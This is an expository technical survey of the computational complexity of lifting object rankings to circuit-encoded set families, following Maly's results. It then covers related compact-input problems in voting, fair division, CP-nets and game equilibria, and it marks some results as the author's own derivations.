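A family as large as the town's is too big to list, so an algorithm has to work from a description of it. In 2020 Maly showed that such descriptions can make order lifting exponentially harder, and he published the full proofs in 2022. His circuits are list encodings, and the given ranking of the objects is their order in the characteristic vectors.

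For dominance and strict independence, the results compare as follows with those for explicit families:

| Problem | Explicit family | Circuit-encoded family |
|---|---|---|
| Orderable for a given ranking, complete ranking of the sets | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Strongly orderable, complete ranking of the sets | Π₂ᵖ-complete | NEXP-hard, in Π₂ᴱ |
| Strongly orderable, partial order on the sets | coNP-complete | coNEXP-complete |
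| Orderable for a given ranking, partial order on the sets | in P | in EXP |
| Weakly orderable, either kind of order | NP-complete | not treated by Maly |

The results in the first two rows also hold for plain independence, with or without ties, and with the extension rule added. Unlike the explicit results, the NEXP- and coNEXP-hardness results rule out polynomial-time algorithms even if P = NP.

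Maly states no bound for the problem in the fourth row, but it is in EXP because an algorithm can write out the family in exponential time and then run the polynomial-time procedure that collects all forced preferences. He conjectures that the explicit version is P-complete. If this were proved with a polylog-time reduction, padding would make the circuit version EXP-complete.

For partial orders with plain independence, the entry is "coNEXP-c." in the 2020 paper's table and "always" in the 2022 table. The entries differ because they cover different kinds of ranking. If both ties and undecided pairs are allowed, a suitable ranking always exists. If ties are not allowed, plain and strict independence coincide, and the problem is coNEXP-complete.

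### Writing out the family

The upper bound for a given ranking of the objects is easy to prove. A circuit with p inputs describes a string of at most $2^p$ bits. A nondeterministic algorithm evaluates the circuit at every position to write down the family, then guesses a ranking of its sets and checks the axioms. Strict independence must be checked for every pair of sets and every object, which takes $N^2k$ checks for N sets over k objects. The string has at least Nk bits, so there are at most $4^p$ checks, each of which searches the list for two more sets. The total time is therefore exponential in p.

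For example, a circuit with 60 inputs can describe $2^{30}$ sets over $2^{30}$ objects. A ranking of these sets is a list of $2^{30}$ numbers of 30 bits each, or about four gigabytes. This list serves as the exponentially long proof needed to show that the problem is in NEXP.

### One bit of the family costs one literal

For the lower bound, Maly applies the Conversion Lemma to his reduction from 3-SAT. If the reduction is polylog-time, the lemma carries NEXP-hardness over from SUCCINCT SAT.

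The formula must therefore be laid out so that an algorithm can jump to any literal. In Maly's example, the formula starts with the number of variables, n, and every literal takes one sign bit and log n + 1 digits. The extra digit allows a pattern that marks an empty place in a clause with fewer than three literals. With 100 variables, a literal takes nine bits and a clause takes 27.

For n variables and m clauses, the ground set has 4n + 12m + 2 objects:

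- a worst and a best object for each of the two sets $X_i^t$ and $X_i^f$ of a variable;
- four objects for each of the three places in a clause, namely y, z, "top" and "bottom";
- the two objects $v_1$ and $v_2$.

(Maly's proof has 4n + 12m + 3, one more than the construction contains, but nothing depends on the difference.) The family consists of these sets:

| Sets | Number | What the algorithm reads |
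|---|---|---|
| $X_i^t$ and $X_i^f$ | 2n | nothing |
| Copies of these sets for each place in a clause | 6m | the variable at that place |
| {z}, {z, top} and {z, bottom} | 9m | nothing |
| Copies with top or bottom added | 6m | the literal at that place |
| Chains from a copy down to {top} or {bottom} | 36m² + 18m | the literal at that place |

There are 36m² + 39m + 2n sets in total. This number depends only on n and m, and so does the place of each set in the list. To compute the bit at a given position, the algorithm

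1. reads n and finds m from the length of the formula;
2. divides the position by the number of objects, which gives the number of the set and the number of the object;
3. works out from the set's number which kind of set it is and, where relevant, its clause, its place in the clause and its position in the chain;
4. reads the literal at that place, if the table requires one;
5. outputs 1 if the set contains the object, and 0 otherwise.

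Suppose there are 100 variables and 400 clauses, and clause 7 is "$x_{12}$ or not $x_{30}$ or $x_{55}$". To decide whether the third set in the chain from place 1 of clause 7 to {top} contains the best object of $X_{30}^f$, the algorithm reads the nine bits at that place. They encode $x_{12}$ without a negation, so the chain starts from a copy of $X_{12}^f$. The third set lacks the two worst objects of the first. The only variable's best object it contains is that of $X_{12}^f$, so the answer bit is 0. The algorithm does not need the other 10,791 bits of the clauses.

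The construction assumes that each clause contains three different variables, but the clauses in the proof for SUCCINCT SAT can repeat a literal. Giving every position in a clause its own new variable solves this. The clause "a or b or c" becomes "a′ or b′ or c′", and additional clauses require a to be true if a′ is, and likewise for b and c. Each additional clause has only two literals, so it becomes two clauses, one with a new variable u and one with its negation. Every new clause depends on only one old clause, so the change is local.

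The Conversion Lemma turns a small circuit for a formula into a small circuit for a family. If the formula has $2^{200}$ variables and as many clauses, the ground set has about $2^{204}$ objects and the family has about $2^{405}$ sets. Listing the family explicitly takes about $2^{609}$ bits, but a position in that list has about 610 binary digits, so the circuit remains small.

The same circuit proves that strong orderability is NEXP-hard, because the family is strongly orderable exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The reductions for the variants with ties, plain independence or the extension rule add more helper sets, which are just as local. For example, the sets A, B, C and D that rule out ties depend only on the index of their variable.

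### Partial orders

For partial orders, Maly applies the Conversion Lemma to his reduction from TAUT, whose succinct version is coNEXP-complete. A formula with n variables and m terms gives 2n + 9m + 4 objects. Most of the sets in the family depend only on n and m, including those in the chain that starts and ends at {u, v} and those that encode the truth values. Only five sets for each literal depend on the formula itself. They link the objects of the literal's variable to the objects of its term, so computing any bit again requires reading at most one literal.

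Membership in coNEXP follows as in the explicit case, once an algorithm has written out the family.

### Weak orderability

Maly does not consider weak orderability for circuits, but his reduction from betweenness extends to them. The following argument is derived here and is not a published theorem. The reduction gives each triple a fixed number of sets and four new objects, so every bit of the family depends on at most one triple. The remaining question is whether 3-SAT reduces to betweenness in polylog time.

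It does. Take an item P as a pivot, an item F, and two items for each variable x, one for x and one for its negation. The triple (x, P, not x) puts these two on opposite sides of P. A literal is true if its item is on the opposite side from F. For each clause "a or b or c", add new items w, w′, p and q with the triples

(w, P, w′), (a, p, b), (p, P, w), (w′, q, c), (q, P, F).

The second and third triples prevent a, b and w from all being on the same side of P, since p lies between a and b but on the opposite side of P from w. The last two do the same for w′, c and F. If a and b are both false, w must be on the true side and w′ on the false side, which forces c to be true. In every other case w can go on the false side, and c can be on either side. The triples for a clause therefore have a solution exactly when the clause is true. Each triple depends on at most one clause, so weak orderability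 for dominance and strict independence is NEXP-complete when the family is encoded as a circuit. This holds for complete rankings and for partial orders.

### Between NEXP and Π₂ᴱ

In the second row of the table, the lower and upper bounds do not match. The question "does every ranking of the objects have a suitable ranking of the sets?" has the form of a Π₂ᴱ problem, because both rankings have at most exponential length. The reduction from 3-SAT gives only NEXP-hardness. Maly thinks the problem is very likely Π₂ᴱ-complete. To prove this, he would have applied the Conversion Lemma to his reduction from Π₂-SAT, but he knew of no proof that succinct Π₂-SAT is Π₂ᴱ-hard.

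Extending the grid construction for SUCCINCT SAT to a second kind of variable gives that proof. The remaining step is to check that the reduction from Π₂-SAT to strong orderability is polylog-time.

The formula can list its universally quantified w-variables first and include a count of them. In the grid formula, these are consecutive cells of the first row, so renumbering them takes a comparison and an addition. For each w-variable, Maly's reduction adds a fixed number of objects, the sets {$w^t$}, {$w^f$} and {$w^t$, $w^f$}, some copies and their helper chains. All of these depend only on the variable's index and the size of the formula, so the algorithm computes them without reading any new input. The rest of the family works as before.

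By this derivation, strong orderability for complete rankings is Π₂ᴱ-complete when a circuit encodes the family. The same holds for plain independence, the extension rule and rankings without ties, because Maly's Π₂ᵖ-hardness proofs for these cases are equally local. No later paper appears to state the result.

The theorems in *Rules with parameters in modal logic II* (2019) offer a second route to the missing step. The paper contains complete problems for every level of the exponential hierarchy, and these problems are about families of sets. One form of the second-level problem is to decide whether, for every family $X_1$ of subsets of an n-element set, there is a family $X_2$ such that a short condition φ holds for all subsets $t_1, \dots, t_m$. The condition can depend only on whether an element is in a given $t_i$ and whether a given $t_i$ is in $X_1$ or $X_2$.

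This is the succinct version of Π₂-SAT in different notation. The propositional formula has a variable for each statement "t is in $X_j$", where t is a subset, and a copy of φ for every choice of $t_1, \dots, t_m$. With n = 20 and m = 3, each family has 1,048,576 variables and there are $2^{60}$ copies of φ. It takes only 60 bits to specify a copy, so a small circuit can compute its clauses from those bits.

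Two papers from 2016 contain similar problems. *On Quantified Propositional Logics and the Exponential Time Hierarchy* extends quantified formulas with quantifiers over boolean functions. Deciding whether such a formula is true is Π₂ᴱ-complete if its function quantifiers have the pattern "for all, there is". A ranking of exponentially many sets is a boolean function that takes the numbers of two sets and returns 1 if the first ranks below the second. *Complete Problems of Propositional Logic for the Exponential Hierarchy* starts from the observation that complete problems for large classes such as Π₂ᴱ had received little attention, which may explain why the gap remained open.

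An earlier paper on arithmetic, *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014), uses a related technique. Its hardness proof has to evaluate a condition on exponentially long strings. The circuit for this condition is too large for a polynomial-time reduction to write down, so the proof describes it with a second, small circuit.

Maly showed that computing a lifted ranking is hard even for explicit families known to be strongly orderable. By the same argument, Π₂ᴱ-completeness implies that no exponential-time algorithm can compute a lifted ranking for circuit-encoded families known to be strongly orderable unless coNEXP equals Π₂ᴱ.

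### Forty candidates instead of exponentially many

All these hardness proofs need exponentially many objects. A formula with $2^{40}$ clauses becomes a family over more than 13 trillion objects, far more than the number of candidates in any election. In an ordinary election the ballot names the candidates, so the number of candidates k is at most the length of the input. The same bound always holds for the number of objects in a membership encoding, since the circuit has one input for each object. It also holds for a list encoding if the input includes the names.

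The upper bounds are then lower for several problems. There are at most $k! \le 2^{k \log_2 k}$ rankings of the objects and at most $2^k - 1$ non-empty sets. Both numbers are exponential in $k$, so an exponential-time algorithm can write out the family without repetitions and go through every ranking. This derivation does not appear in Maly's papers.

For partial orders, the algorithm collects the forced preferences for each ranking in turn. With $N$ sets, this takes at most $N^2 \le 4^k$ rounds. If no ranking leads to a cycle, the family is strongly orderable. The algorithm is deterministic and runs in exponential time, so the problem is in EXP instead of being coNEXP-complete.

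For complete rankings, a nondeterministic algorithm loops over every ranking of the objects, guessing a ranking of the sets for each one and checking it. With 40 objects, each ranking of the sets takes up to 44 trillion bits, and the guesses total fewer than $10^{62}$ bits. Their total length is still only exponential in k, so the problem is in NEXP.

An algorithm cannot try every ranking in exponential time when there are exponentially many objects. For example, $2^{40}$ objects have about $2^{42{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ rankings. The algorithm can still guess one ranking in exponential time, because writing it down takes only about 42 trillion bits.

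| Problem, with strict independence | Exponentially many objects | Objects listed one by one |
|---|---|---|
| Given ranking, complete | NEXP-complete | NP-hard, in NEXP |
| Strong, complete | Π₂ᴱ-complete (derived) | Π₂ᵖ-hard, in NEXP |
| Strong, partial | coNEXP-complete | coNP-hard, in EXP |
| Weak, complete | NEXP-complete (derived) | NP-hard, in NEXP |
| Weak, partial | NEXP-complete (derived) | NP-hard, in EXP |

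The lower bounds in the last column come from the explicit problems, where the family is written out as a list. A polynomial-time algorithm can convert such a list into either circuit encoding by building it into the circuit, so the circuit-encoded problems are at least as hard as the explicit ones.

Maly's published proof gives no stronger result for an ordinary election. His reduction uses 12 objects for each clause and four for each variable, so k listed objects can encode fewer than k/12 clauses. Forty candidates, for example, are enough for two clauses over three variables. A formula encoded this way is no longer than the list of candidates, and deciding whether it is satisfiable is an NP problem. The family that encodes it has polynomially many sets, so the circuit is at most polynomially smaller than a list of those sets.

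It is therefore open whether the full blow-up happens with a short list of candidates. If P = NP, the bounds do not even rule out polynomial-time algorithms. A proof of NEXP-hardness would need a construction that identifies variables and clauses by combinations of a few objects, as a binary number identifies a position with a few digits, instead of giving each one its own objects. The helper chains would also have to be redesigned, since each step removes the best or the worst object of a set, so a chain over k objects has at most k sets.

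### Ten candidates, or three

Maly notes that his reductions need large ground sets, but elections seldom have more than ten candidates. He suggests studying the *parametrized complexity* of the problems, which measures running time in terms of both the input size and a parameter, here the number of objects.

For membership encodings with k candidates, an algorithm can evaluate the circuit on all $2^k - 1$ non-empty sets and then solve an explicit problem whose size depends only on k. If k is fixed, the running time is proportional to the time for one circuit evaluation, plus a constant. Ten candidates give at most 1,023 sets and 3,628,800 rankings. Because the axioms are symmetric, a ranking and its reverse give the same result, so only 1,814,400 rankings need checking. For partial orders, checking each ranking takes one run of the polynomial-time procedure.

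With list encodings, by contrast, deciding whether a family is orderable is coNP-hard even with three objects, provided that the list may repeat sets. This holds whether orderability is required for a given ranking, for every ranking or for some ranking. To see why, take any circuit D and number each list entry by an input a for D and a number j from 1 to 7. The entry is the j-th non-empty subset of {1,2,3} if D accepts a, and {1} otherwise. If D accepts some input, the family contains all seven non-empty subsets, and no relation satisfies both dominance and strict independence. If D accepts nothing, the family is just {1}, which is trivially orderable. Deciding whether a circuit accepts nothing is coNP-hard, so deciding orderability is too.

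It is also coNP-complete for any fixed number of objects. Removing sets never makes the axioms harder to satisfy, so the positions of the sets that cause the conflict are a short proof that the answer is no. For dominance and plain independence with a complete ranking, the same construction works with six objects and their 63 non-empty subsets.

This hardness comes from finding out which sets a list contains, which is NP-complete even with two objects, and not from ranking them. The example also shows that the "in P" entry for partial orders and a given ranking does not carry over to lists described by circuits, however few objects there are. A membership circuit for the same three objects takes only seven evaluations, one for each nonempty set.

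### What circuits are meant to measure

Maly writes that circuits are not commonly used to describe families of sets. He considers them useful for showing how much harder a succinct representation can make a problem in the worst case, because they can simulate many of the languages used in practice. In 2020 he drew the practical conclusion that recognizing strongly orderable families may become intractable even when there is no time pressure.

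Hardness for circuits does not by itself imply hardness for formulas, but for lists a formula can also describe a hard family. This too is a derivation. One can add objects that belong to no set until the number of objects is a power of two, and repeat some set until the number of sets is too. Neither change affects the axioms. Apart from the few bits at the start that give the number of objects, the digits of a position now split into fields for the kind of set, the clause, the place, the step in the chain and the object.

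Computing a bit takes one lookup of a literal and a few additions and comparisons, which have polynomial-size formulas. Jahanjou and colleagues showed that each digit of the literal need depend on only a constant number of digits of the clause number. Substituting these lookups into the additions and comparisons gives a formula of polynomial size. Lifting a given ranking to a complete one is therefore NEXP-complete even if a propositional formula computes the bits of the list. The hard cases differ from a statute in their exponential ground set, not in their use of gates instead of formulas.

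Problems with circuits as inputs also have applications outside social choice, in hardware and software engineering, according to *Reducing NEXP-complete problems to DQBF* (2022). DQBF is satisfiability for quantified formulas that specify which variables each variable may depend on. The paper reduces succinct 3-colorability to DQBF, then gives a general method for reducing any problem in NEXP to it. The aim is to let DQBF solvers handle these problems, much as SAT solvers handle NP-complete ones.

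The method applies directly to lifting a given ranking. The unknown ranking of the sets becomes a variable that depends on the digits of the numbers of two sets and is true if the first set ranks below the second. Strong orderability in an ordinary election also reduces to DQBF, because the problem is in NEXP when the candidates are listed, but this reduction is not possible with exponentially many objects unless NEXP equals Π₂ᴱ.

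## Voting, allocation and game problems with compact inputs

Lifting a ranking to the sets of a circuit-encoded family is NEXP-complete, but few other preference problems become that hard when their inputs are compact. Most stay within the polynomial hierarchy, mainly because the *witness*, the object that proves an answer, is short. A witness might be a coalition, a false report or a ranking.

A voter's ranking of the committees that the town's statute allows has more than 600 billion entries, but other questions about the statute have short witnesses. The committees {2,3} and {2,3,4}, which take 80 bits to write down, prove that adding a member can make an admissible committee inadmissible.

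Suppose a small circuit describes an input of N bits. A witness of about log N bits is short relative to the circuit, and an algorithm can often check it with a few circuit evaluations. The problem is then in NP if the witness proves a yes-answer, and in coNP if it proves a no-answer. If the check has to compare the witness with exponentially many alternatives, this adds a universal quantifier, and the problem moves to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the witness has about N bits, an algorithm needs exponential time to write it down, and the problem's complexity can rise to NEXP.

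You can often tell which case applies from the explicit version of a problem. There are only polynomially many strings of c log N bits, so an algorithm given all N bits of input can try every short witness, and every alternative, in polynomial time. Problems with short witnesses are therefore usually in P when the input is written out. An explicit problem that is NP-complete cannot have witnesses this short unless P = NP.

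### One or two coalitions

A *simple game* is a yes-no voting system in which the coalition of all voters wins, the empty coalition loses, and a winning coalition still wins when more voters join it. Given a list of the winning coalitions, an algorithm can check the last condition by adding each missing voter to each coalition and looking for the result in the list. Freixas and colleagues showed that this test is coNP-complete when the input is a propositional formula describing the winning coalitions instead of a list. Two coalitions are enough to verify a no-answer, a winning one and a losing one that contains it.

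A short reduction shows why the test is hard. Take any formula φ over some voters, add three voters a, b and c, and let a coalition win if it satisfies

$a \land (b \lor \lnot c \lor \lnot\varphi)$.

If φ is unsatisfiable, a coalition wins exactly when it contains a, so the rule is a simple game with dictator a. If a coalition S satisfies φ, then S ∪ {a} wins but S ∪ {a, c} loses, so the rule is not monotone. The rule is therefore a simple game exactly when φ is unsatisfiable.

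Explicit lists vary in length, so some problems with explicit input are already hard. A simple game is *strong* if the complement of every losing coalition wins. A losing coalition whose complement also loses is therefore a witness that the game is not strong. In the earlier game of 20 pairs, where a bill passes if both members of some pair support it, any coalition with exactly one voter from each pair is a witness.

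| Description of the game | Is the game strong? |
|---|---|
| All winning, all losing or all maximal losing coalitions | in P |
| Minimal winning coalitions | coNP-complete |
| A weight for each voter and a quota | coNP-complete |

The witness has the same length in every row, and only the input length changes. If the input lists the maximal losing coalitions, an algorithm only needs to look for two of them that together include every voter. The list of minimal winning coalitions can be exponentially shorter, as in the game of pairs, and trying every coalition then takes exponential time.

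When the game is given by weights, the problem includes partition as a special case. If the weights add up to 2s and the quota is s + 1, two complementary coalitions both lose exactly when each weighs s. For example, with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a quota of 6, the first and last voters together weigh 5, as do the middle two, so both coalitions lose.

### A false report

In an auction or an election, a *choice rule* maps the participants' reported preferences to an outcome. It is *strategy-proof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. Golowich and Li (2022), in *On the Computational Properties of Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, compared two ways of describing the rule and the participants' payoffs. With a table of payoffs, an algorithm can verify strategy-proofness in polynomial time by checking that no misreport gives a higher payoff. If circuits are used instead, the problem is coNP-complete.

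A sealed-bid auction with 20 bidders and 1,000 possible valuations each has $10^{60}$ combinations of reports, but a witness that some bidder can gain by lying consists of only 20 valuations and one false bid. For example, if the highest bidder pays her own bid, a bidder who values the good at 100 gains by bidding 51 when the others value it at 50 or less and bid honestly.

Checking whether a rule is strategy-proof is hard even with one participant. Suppose her type consists of a string a and a bit b, and the rule awards her a prize if b = 1 and a circuit D accepts a. She wants the prize whatever her type. If D accepts some string, a participant with b = 0 can win by reporting that string and b = 1. If D accepts no string, no report wins the prize. The rule is therefore strategy-proof exactly when D is unsatisfiable.

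Golowich and Li also studied a stronger property, which depends on the order in which participants reveal information. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever a participant answers a question, the worst outcome that can follow an honest answer is at least as good as the best that can follow a lie. An ascending auction has this property, but a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid is only strategy-proof.

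Deciding whether a rule has such a mechanism is also coNP-complete, even though the natural witness for a yes-answer is the mechanism itself, a tree of questions that may be exponentially larger than the circuit. Golowich and Li proved that, when there are finitely many types, no suitable mechanism exists exactly when the questioning can reach a dead end. A dead end is a set of possible types for each participant, with more than one combination left, for which no further yes-or-no question is "obvious" in the sense above. They also showed that a suitable dead end can be verified in polynomial time, so no-answers have short proofs. An exponentially long witness in a problem's definition therefore suggests NEXP-hardness but does not establish it, since a theorem may supply a shorter witness for the opposite answer.

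### An allocation of goods

Bouveret and Lang (2008), in *Efficiency and Envy-freeness in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, have each agent use a propositional formula, with one variable for each good, to describe the bundles that would satisfy her. An allocation may leave goods unassigned. It is *efficient* if no other allocation makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and *envy-free* if no agent prefers another's share to her own.

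In one of their examples, there are three goods a, b and c. Agent 1 wants a, or both b and c. Agent 2 wants a, and agent 3 wants a or b. There are four efficient allocations, and somebody is envious in each:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Who envies whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, c | a | nothing | 3 envies 1 and 2 |
| a | nothing | b | 2 envies 1 |
| b, c | nothing | a | 2 envies 3 |
| nothing | a | b | 1 envies 2 |

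Giving nothing to anyone is envy-free but not efficient.

An efficient and envy-free allocation is an envy-free allocation that no other allocation improves on. Any allocation can be written down briefly, with a few bits per good to record who gets it, so deciding whether an efficient and envy-free one exists is in Σ₂ᵖ. Bouveret and Lang proved that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if an additional good never hurts anyone. If the input listed every bundle, an algorithm could try every pair of allocations in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. With three agents and p goods, for example, there are $4^p$ allocations if goods can be left unassigned, and hence $16^p$ pairs, which is the fourth power of the number of bundles.

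The hardness proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a list of formulas $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ that cannot all be true together has a maximal satisfiable subset that omits $\alpha_1$. The reduction creates an agent for each formula and goods that encode a truth assignment, so that an efficient allocation corresponds to a maximal satisfiable subset. It also adds an agent with the same preferences as agent 1, and both need the same single good. If either of them is satisfied, the other is envious, so an envy-free allocation must leave both unsatisfied. An efficient allocation can do this exactly when some maximal satisfiable subset omits $\alpha_1$.

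The second search is unnecessary if all agents have the same formula and extra goods never hurt. If any bundle satisfies the formula, giving everything to one agent satisfies her, so an efficient allocation must satisfy at least one agent. Envy-freeness then requires it to satisfy all of them. Checking whether an allocation does so takes one evaluation of the formula per agent, and the problem is only NP-complete.

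Restricting how agents value combinations of goods doesn't necessarily make allocation problems easier. According to *On the complexity of efficiency and envy-freeness in fair division*, deciding whether an efficient, envy-free allocation exists is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete when each agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the individual goods. Even checking that a given allocation is efficient is coNP-complete. One number per agent and good already compactly describes preferences over exponentially many bundles.

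### A majority vote over many combinations

On the day of the 2012 presidential election, Californians also voted on eleven referendums, which have 2,048 possible combined results. A *CP-net* describes a voter's preferences over such combinations with a table for each feature, which may depend on the values of other features. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) gives the example of a dinner guest who, other things being equal, prefers meat to fish, red wine with meat and white wine with fish. One dinner is better than another if it can be reached from the other by a sequence of improvements that each change one feature. Here, such a sequence ranks all four dinners from worst to best as fish with red, fish with white, meat with white, and meat with red.

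The witness for a comparison is such a sequence. Lukasiewicz and Malizia consider CP-nets in which no feature depends on itself through a chain of others, each feature has two values, and a sequence of polynomial length exists whenever one outcome is better than another. The last condition keeps the witness short. For majority voting over these nets they found:

- Deciding whether a majority prefers one given outcome to another is NP-complete. The witness is one sequence for each voter in the majority.
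- Deciding whether a given outcome is unbeaten is coNP-complete, and deciding whether any unbeaten outcome exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.
- Deciding whether a given outcome beats all others is Π₂ᵖ-complete, since every rival needs its own majority and sequences.

Before their work, the best known upper bound for most of these problems was exponential time.

Some of the problems are even easier if winning requires unanimity. A unanimous winner must be every voter's favourite outcome. In a net without circular dependencies, we can find a voter's favourite by fixing the best value of each feature in turn. We can therefore check in polynomial time whether all voters have the same favourite, even though the number of outcomes is exponential.

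### Problems with at most one winner

An outcome is a *Condorcet winner* if it wins a majority vote against every other outcome. There can be at most one Condorcet winner, which makes deciding whether one exists easier than the Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem suggested by the definition's form, "there is an x such that for every y".

Gilboa, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity of Unambiguous Problems in Σ₂ᴾ*, represent each voter as a circuit that computes a score for any outcome. They show that deciding whether a Condorcet winner exists is complete for a class they call PCW, which lies between Δ₂ᵖ and S₂ᵖ. Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can get answers to NP questions. For a problem in S₂ᵖ, a polynomial-time check compares a proposed short witness for "yes" with one for "no", and some witness for the correct answer prevails over every possible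 witness for the other answer. S₂ᵖ lies inside both Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ.

The witness for a yes-answer is the Condorcet winner. No-answers also have short witnesses. An outcome y *blocks* x if x does not win against y. Of any two outcomes, at least one blocks the other, so in any set of outcomes, some outcome blocks at least half of the rest. We can build a list by repeatedly adding such an outcome and removing it and the outcomes it blocks from the set. With $2^{40}$ outcomes, this takes at most 40 rounds, and every outcome not on the list is blocked by one that is. If there is no Condorcet winner, each outcome on the list is also blocked by another outcome, so adding at most 40 more outcomes completes the witness. The witness contains at most 80 outcomes of 40 bits each, or 3,200 bits, and every outcome is blocked by one of them.

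Gilboa and colleagues found that the corresponding problem for a *strictly dominant* strategy, one that gives a player a higher payoff than all her others whatever the other players do, is Δ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem has a simple algorithm because a strictly dominant strategy must be the only best response to any fixed choices by the other players. The algorithm finds a best response to one such set of choices, bit by bit, using NP queries. It then uses one more NP query to check whether another strategy ever does at least as well.

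In a *hedonic game*, people split into groups and care only about who is in their own group. If each person values a group by adding up the values they give its members, deciding whether some partition beats every other in a majority vote is PCW-complete. Gilboa and colleagues contrast this with the version in which the partition only has to avoid losing. That version allows several winners, which raises the difficulty to Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

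### Equilibria in games

In a *circuit game*, each player has a circuit that computes her payoff from all players' actions. A *pure Nash equilibrium* assigns each player one action so that no player can gain by changing only her own. If every player has the same fixed number of actions, deciding whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed equilibrium can be checked by evaluating each player's circuit once for each of her actions.

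*Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) greatly weakens the requirement, so that players only have to avoid their worst response, meaning an action that is strictly worse than all their other actions given what the others do. The existence problem remains NP-complete for every fixed number of actions. The witness and the number of candidates to search are unchanged.

The problem becomes easier if some players may fail the requirement. With ten actions each, a randomized algorithm quickly finds a choice of actions in which 90 percent of the players avoid their worst response. Random choices achieve this on average, because each player avoids their worst response with probability at least 9/10. Requiring any larger fixed fraction makes the search NP-hard. If players must instead choose a best response, the threshold is 10 percent.

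Players may also have exponentially many actions, such as all possible bids on bundles of goods. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games* that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A pure strategy profile still has a short description, but checking that it is an equilibrium means ruling out exponentially many deviations.

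Players can also randomize, and a *mixed* equilibrium is one in which nobody can raise her expected payoff by changing her own probabilities. Schoenebeck and Vadhan studied the problem of checking whether a given mixed profile is an equilibrium:

| Game | Checking a given equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Two players, exponentially many strategies | coNP-complete |
| Many players, two strategies each | P^#P-complete |
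| Many players, exponentially many strategies | coNP^#P-complete |

In a two-player game, a single better strategy for either player shows that a pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. Checking whether a strategy is an equilibrium is already hard with one player, who can take a payoff of 0 or submit an input to a circuit and receive its output as the payoff. Taking the 0 is an equilibrium exactly when the circuit accepts no input.

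When many players each have two strategies, there are few deviations to check, but computing one expected payoff means averaging over exponentially many combinations of actions. #P is the class of problems that count short witnesses, and P^#P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide given answers to such counting questions. P^#P contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, so a short witness doesn't guarantee that a problem is in the hierarchy if checking the witness requires exact counting. All three problems are still in PSPACE. If small errors are acceptable, random sampling can replace the exact counting, and a randomized polynomial-time algorithm is enough for the problem in the second row.

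### Exponentially many probabilities

A mixed strategy over $2^{40}$ actions may need $2^{40}$ probabilities. A similar problem arises in ranking sets, and the complexity of one equilibrium problem increases in the same way.

∃GUARANTEENASH is the problem of deciding whether a game has an equilibrium that guarantees each player at least a given payoff. It is NP-complete for two-player games with payoff tables written out in full. Ianovski and Ong (2013), in *∃GUARANTEENASH for Boolean Games is NEXP-hard*, proved that it is NEXP-hard for boolean games, in which each player controls some propositional variables and wants a formula to be true. Schoenebeck and Vadhan show that if a two-player game has a suitable equilibrium, it has one whose description has at most exponential length, so the problem for two-player boolean games is also in NEXP and therefore NEXP-complete.

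Approximation shortens the witness. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every equilibrium has an approximate counterpart in which each player picks uniformly from a list of k strategies, and nobody can gain more than ε by deviating. For n players with at most m strategies each, Schoenebeck and Vadhan quote the sufficient condition

$$k \ge \frac{n^2\log(n^2 m)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For two players with $2^{40}$ strategies each and ε = 0.1, lists of k = 16,800 strategies are enough. Each list takes 84 kilobytes, whereas the exact probabilities would take terabytes. The approximate version of the payoff problem only has to distinguish games with a suitable equilibrium from games without even an approximate one. For two players, this version is in Σ₂ᵖ because it has the form "there are two short lists such that no deviation gains much".

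*Zero-sum games*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, show the same contrast between exact and approximate answers. For a written-out game, linear programming takes polynomial time to find the value, which is the average payoff that the first player can guarantee herself. If a circuit computes the payoffs, finding the exact value is EXP-complete. The list of optimal probabilities is exponentially long, but an algorithm can find them without guessing by writing out the game and solving the linear program. Lifting a given ranking to a partial order is also in EXP because an algorithm can compute the forced preferences instead of guessing them.

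Lipton and Young's *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* proves that each player of a zero-sum game has a nearly optimal strategy that picks uniformly from a list whose length is logarithmic in the number of the opponent's strategies. The first player's list proves that the value is not much lower than claimed, and the second player's list proves that it is not much higher. Both answers therefore have short witnesses, as with the Condorcet winner. *On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games*, by Fortnow, Impagliazzo and colleagues, shows that approximating the value to within a fixed additive error is complete for the version of S₂ᵖ in which inputs are promised not to be borderline cases. The paper also shows that, under a standard assumption, approximating the value to within a constant *factor* is harder, because the value may be so close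 to 0 that an estimate with a small additive error is useless.

### Compressing only the list of votes

An election with few candidates may still have millions of voters. One can list each distinct ballot once, with the number of voters who cast it. This list can be exponentially shorter than a list of every ballot, but Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2016), in *The Complexity of Succinct Elections*, found only one natural problem that becomes harder.

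This format compresses numbers but leaves the structure of the preferences uncompressed. A witness can consist of the number of voters of each kind who should change their ballots, and a number up to a billion takes only 30 binary digits. Algorithms that handled voters one at a time can often handle them in blocks. Suppose an election official wants candidate *p* to win by registering new voters who rank *p* first and *a* second. If *a* has 100 points, *p* will end with 340, and each new ballot adds two points to *a*'s score, the official can register up to (340 − 100) / 2 = 120 of these voters without *a* overtaking *p*. Network flow algorithms also still work because they can handle large capacities written in binary.

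Dynamic programming is an exception, because its tables often have one entry for each possible total. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra constructed an artificial voting rule for which a control problem amounts to subset sum, which is easy when the numbers are written in unary but NP-complete when they are written in binary.

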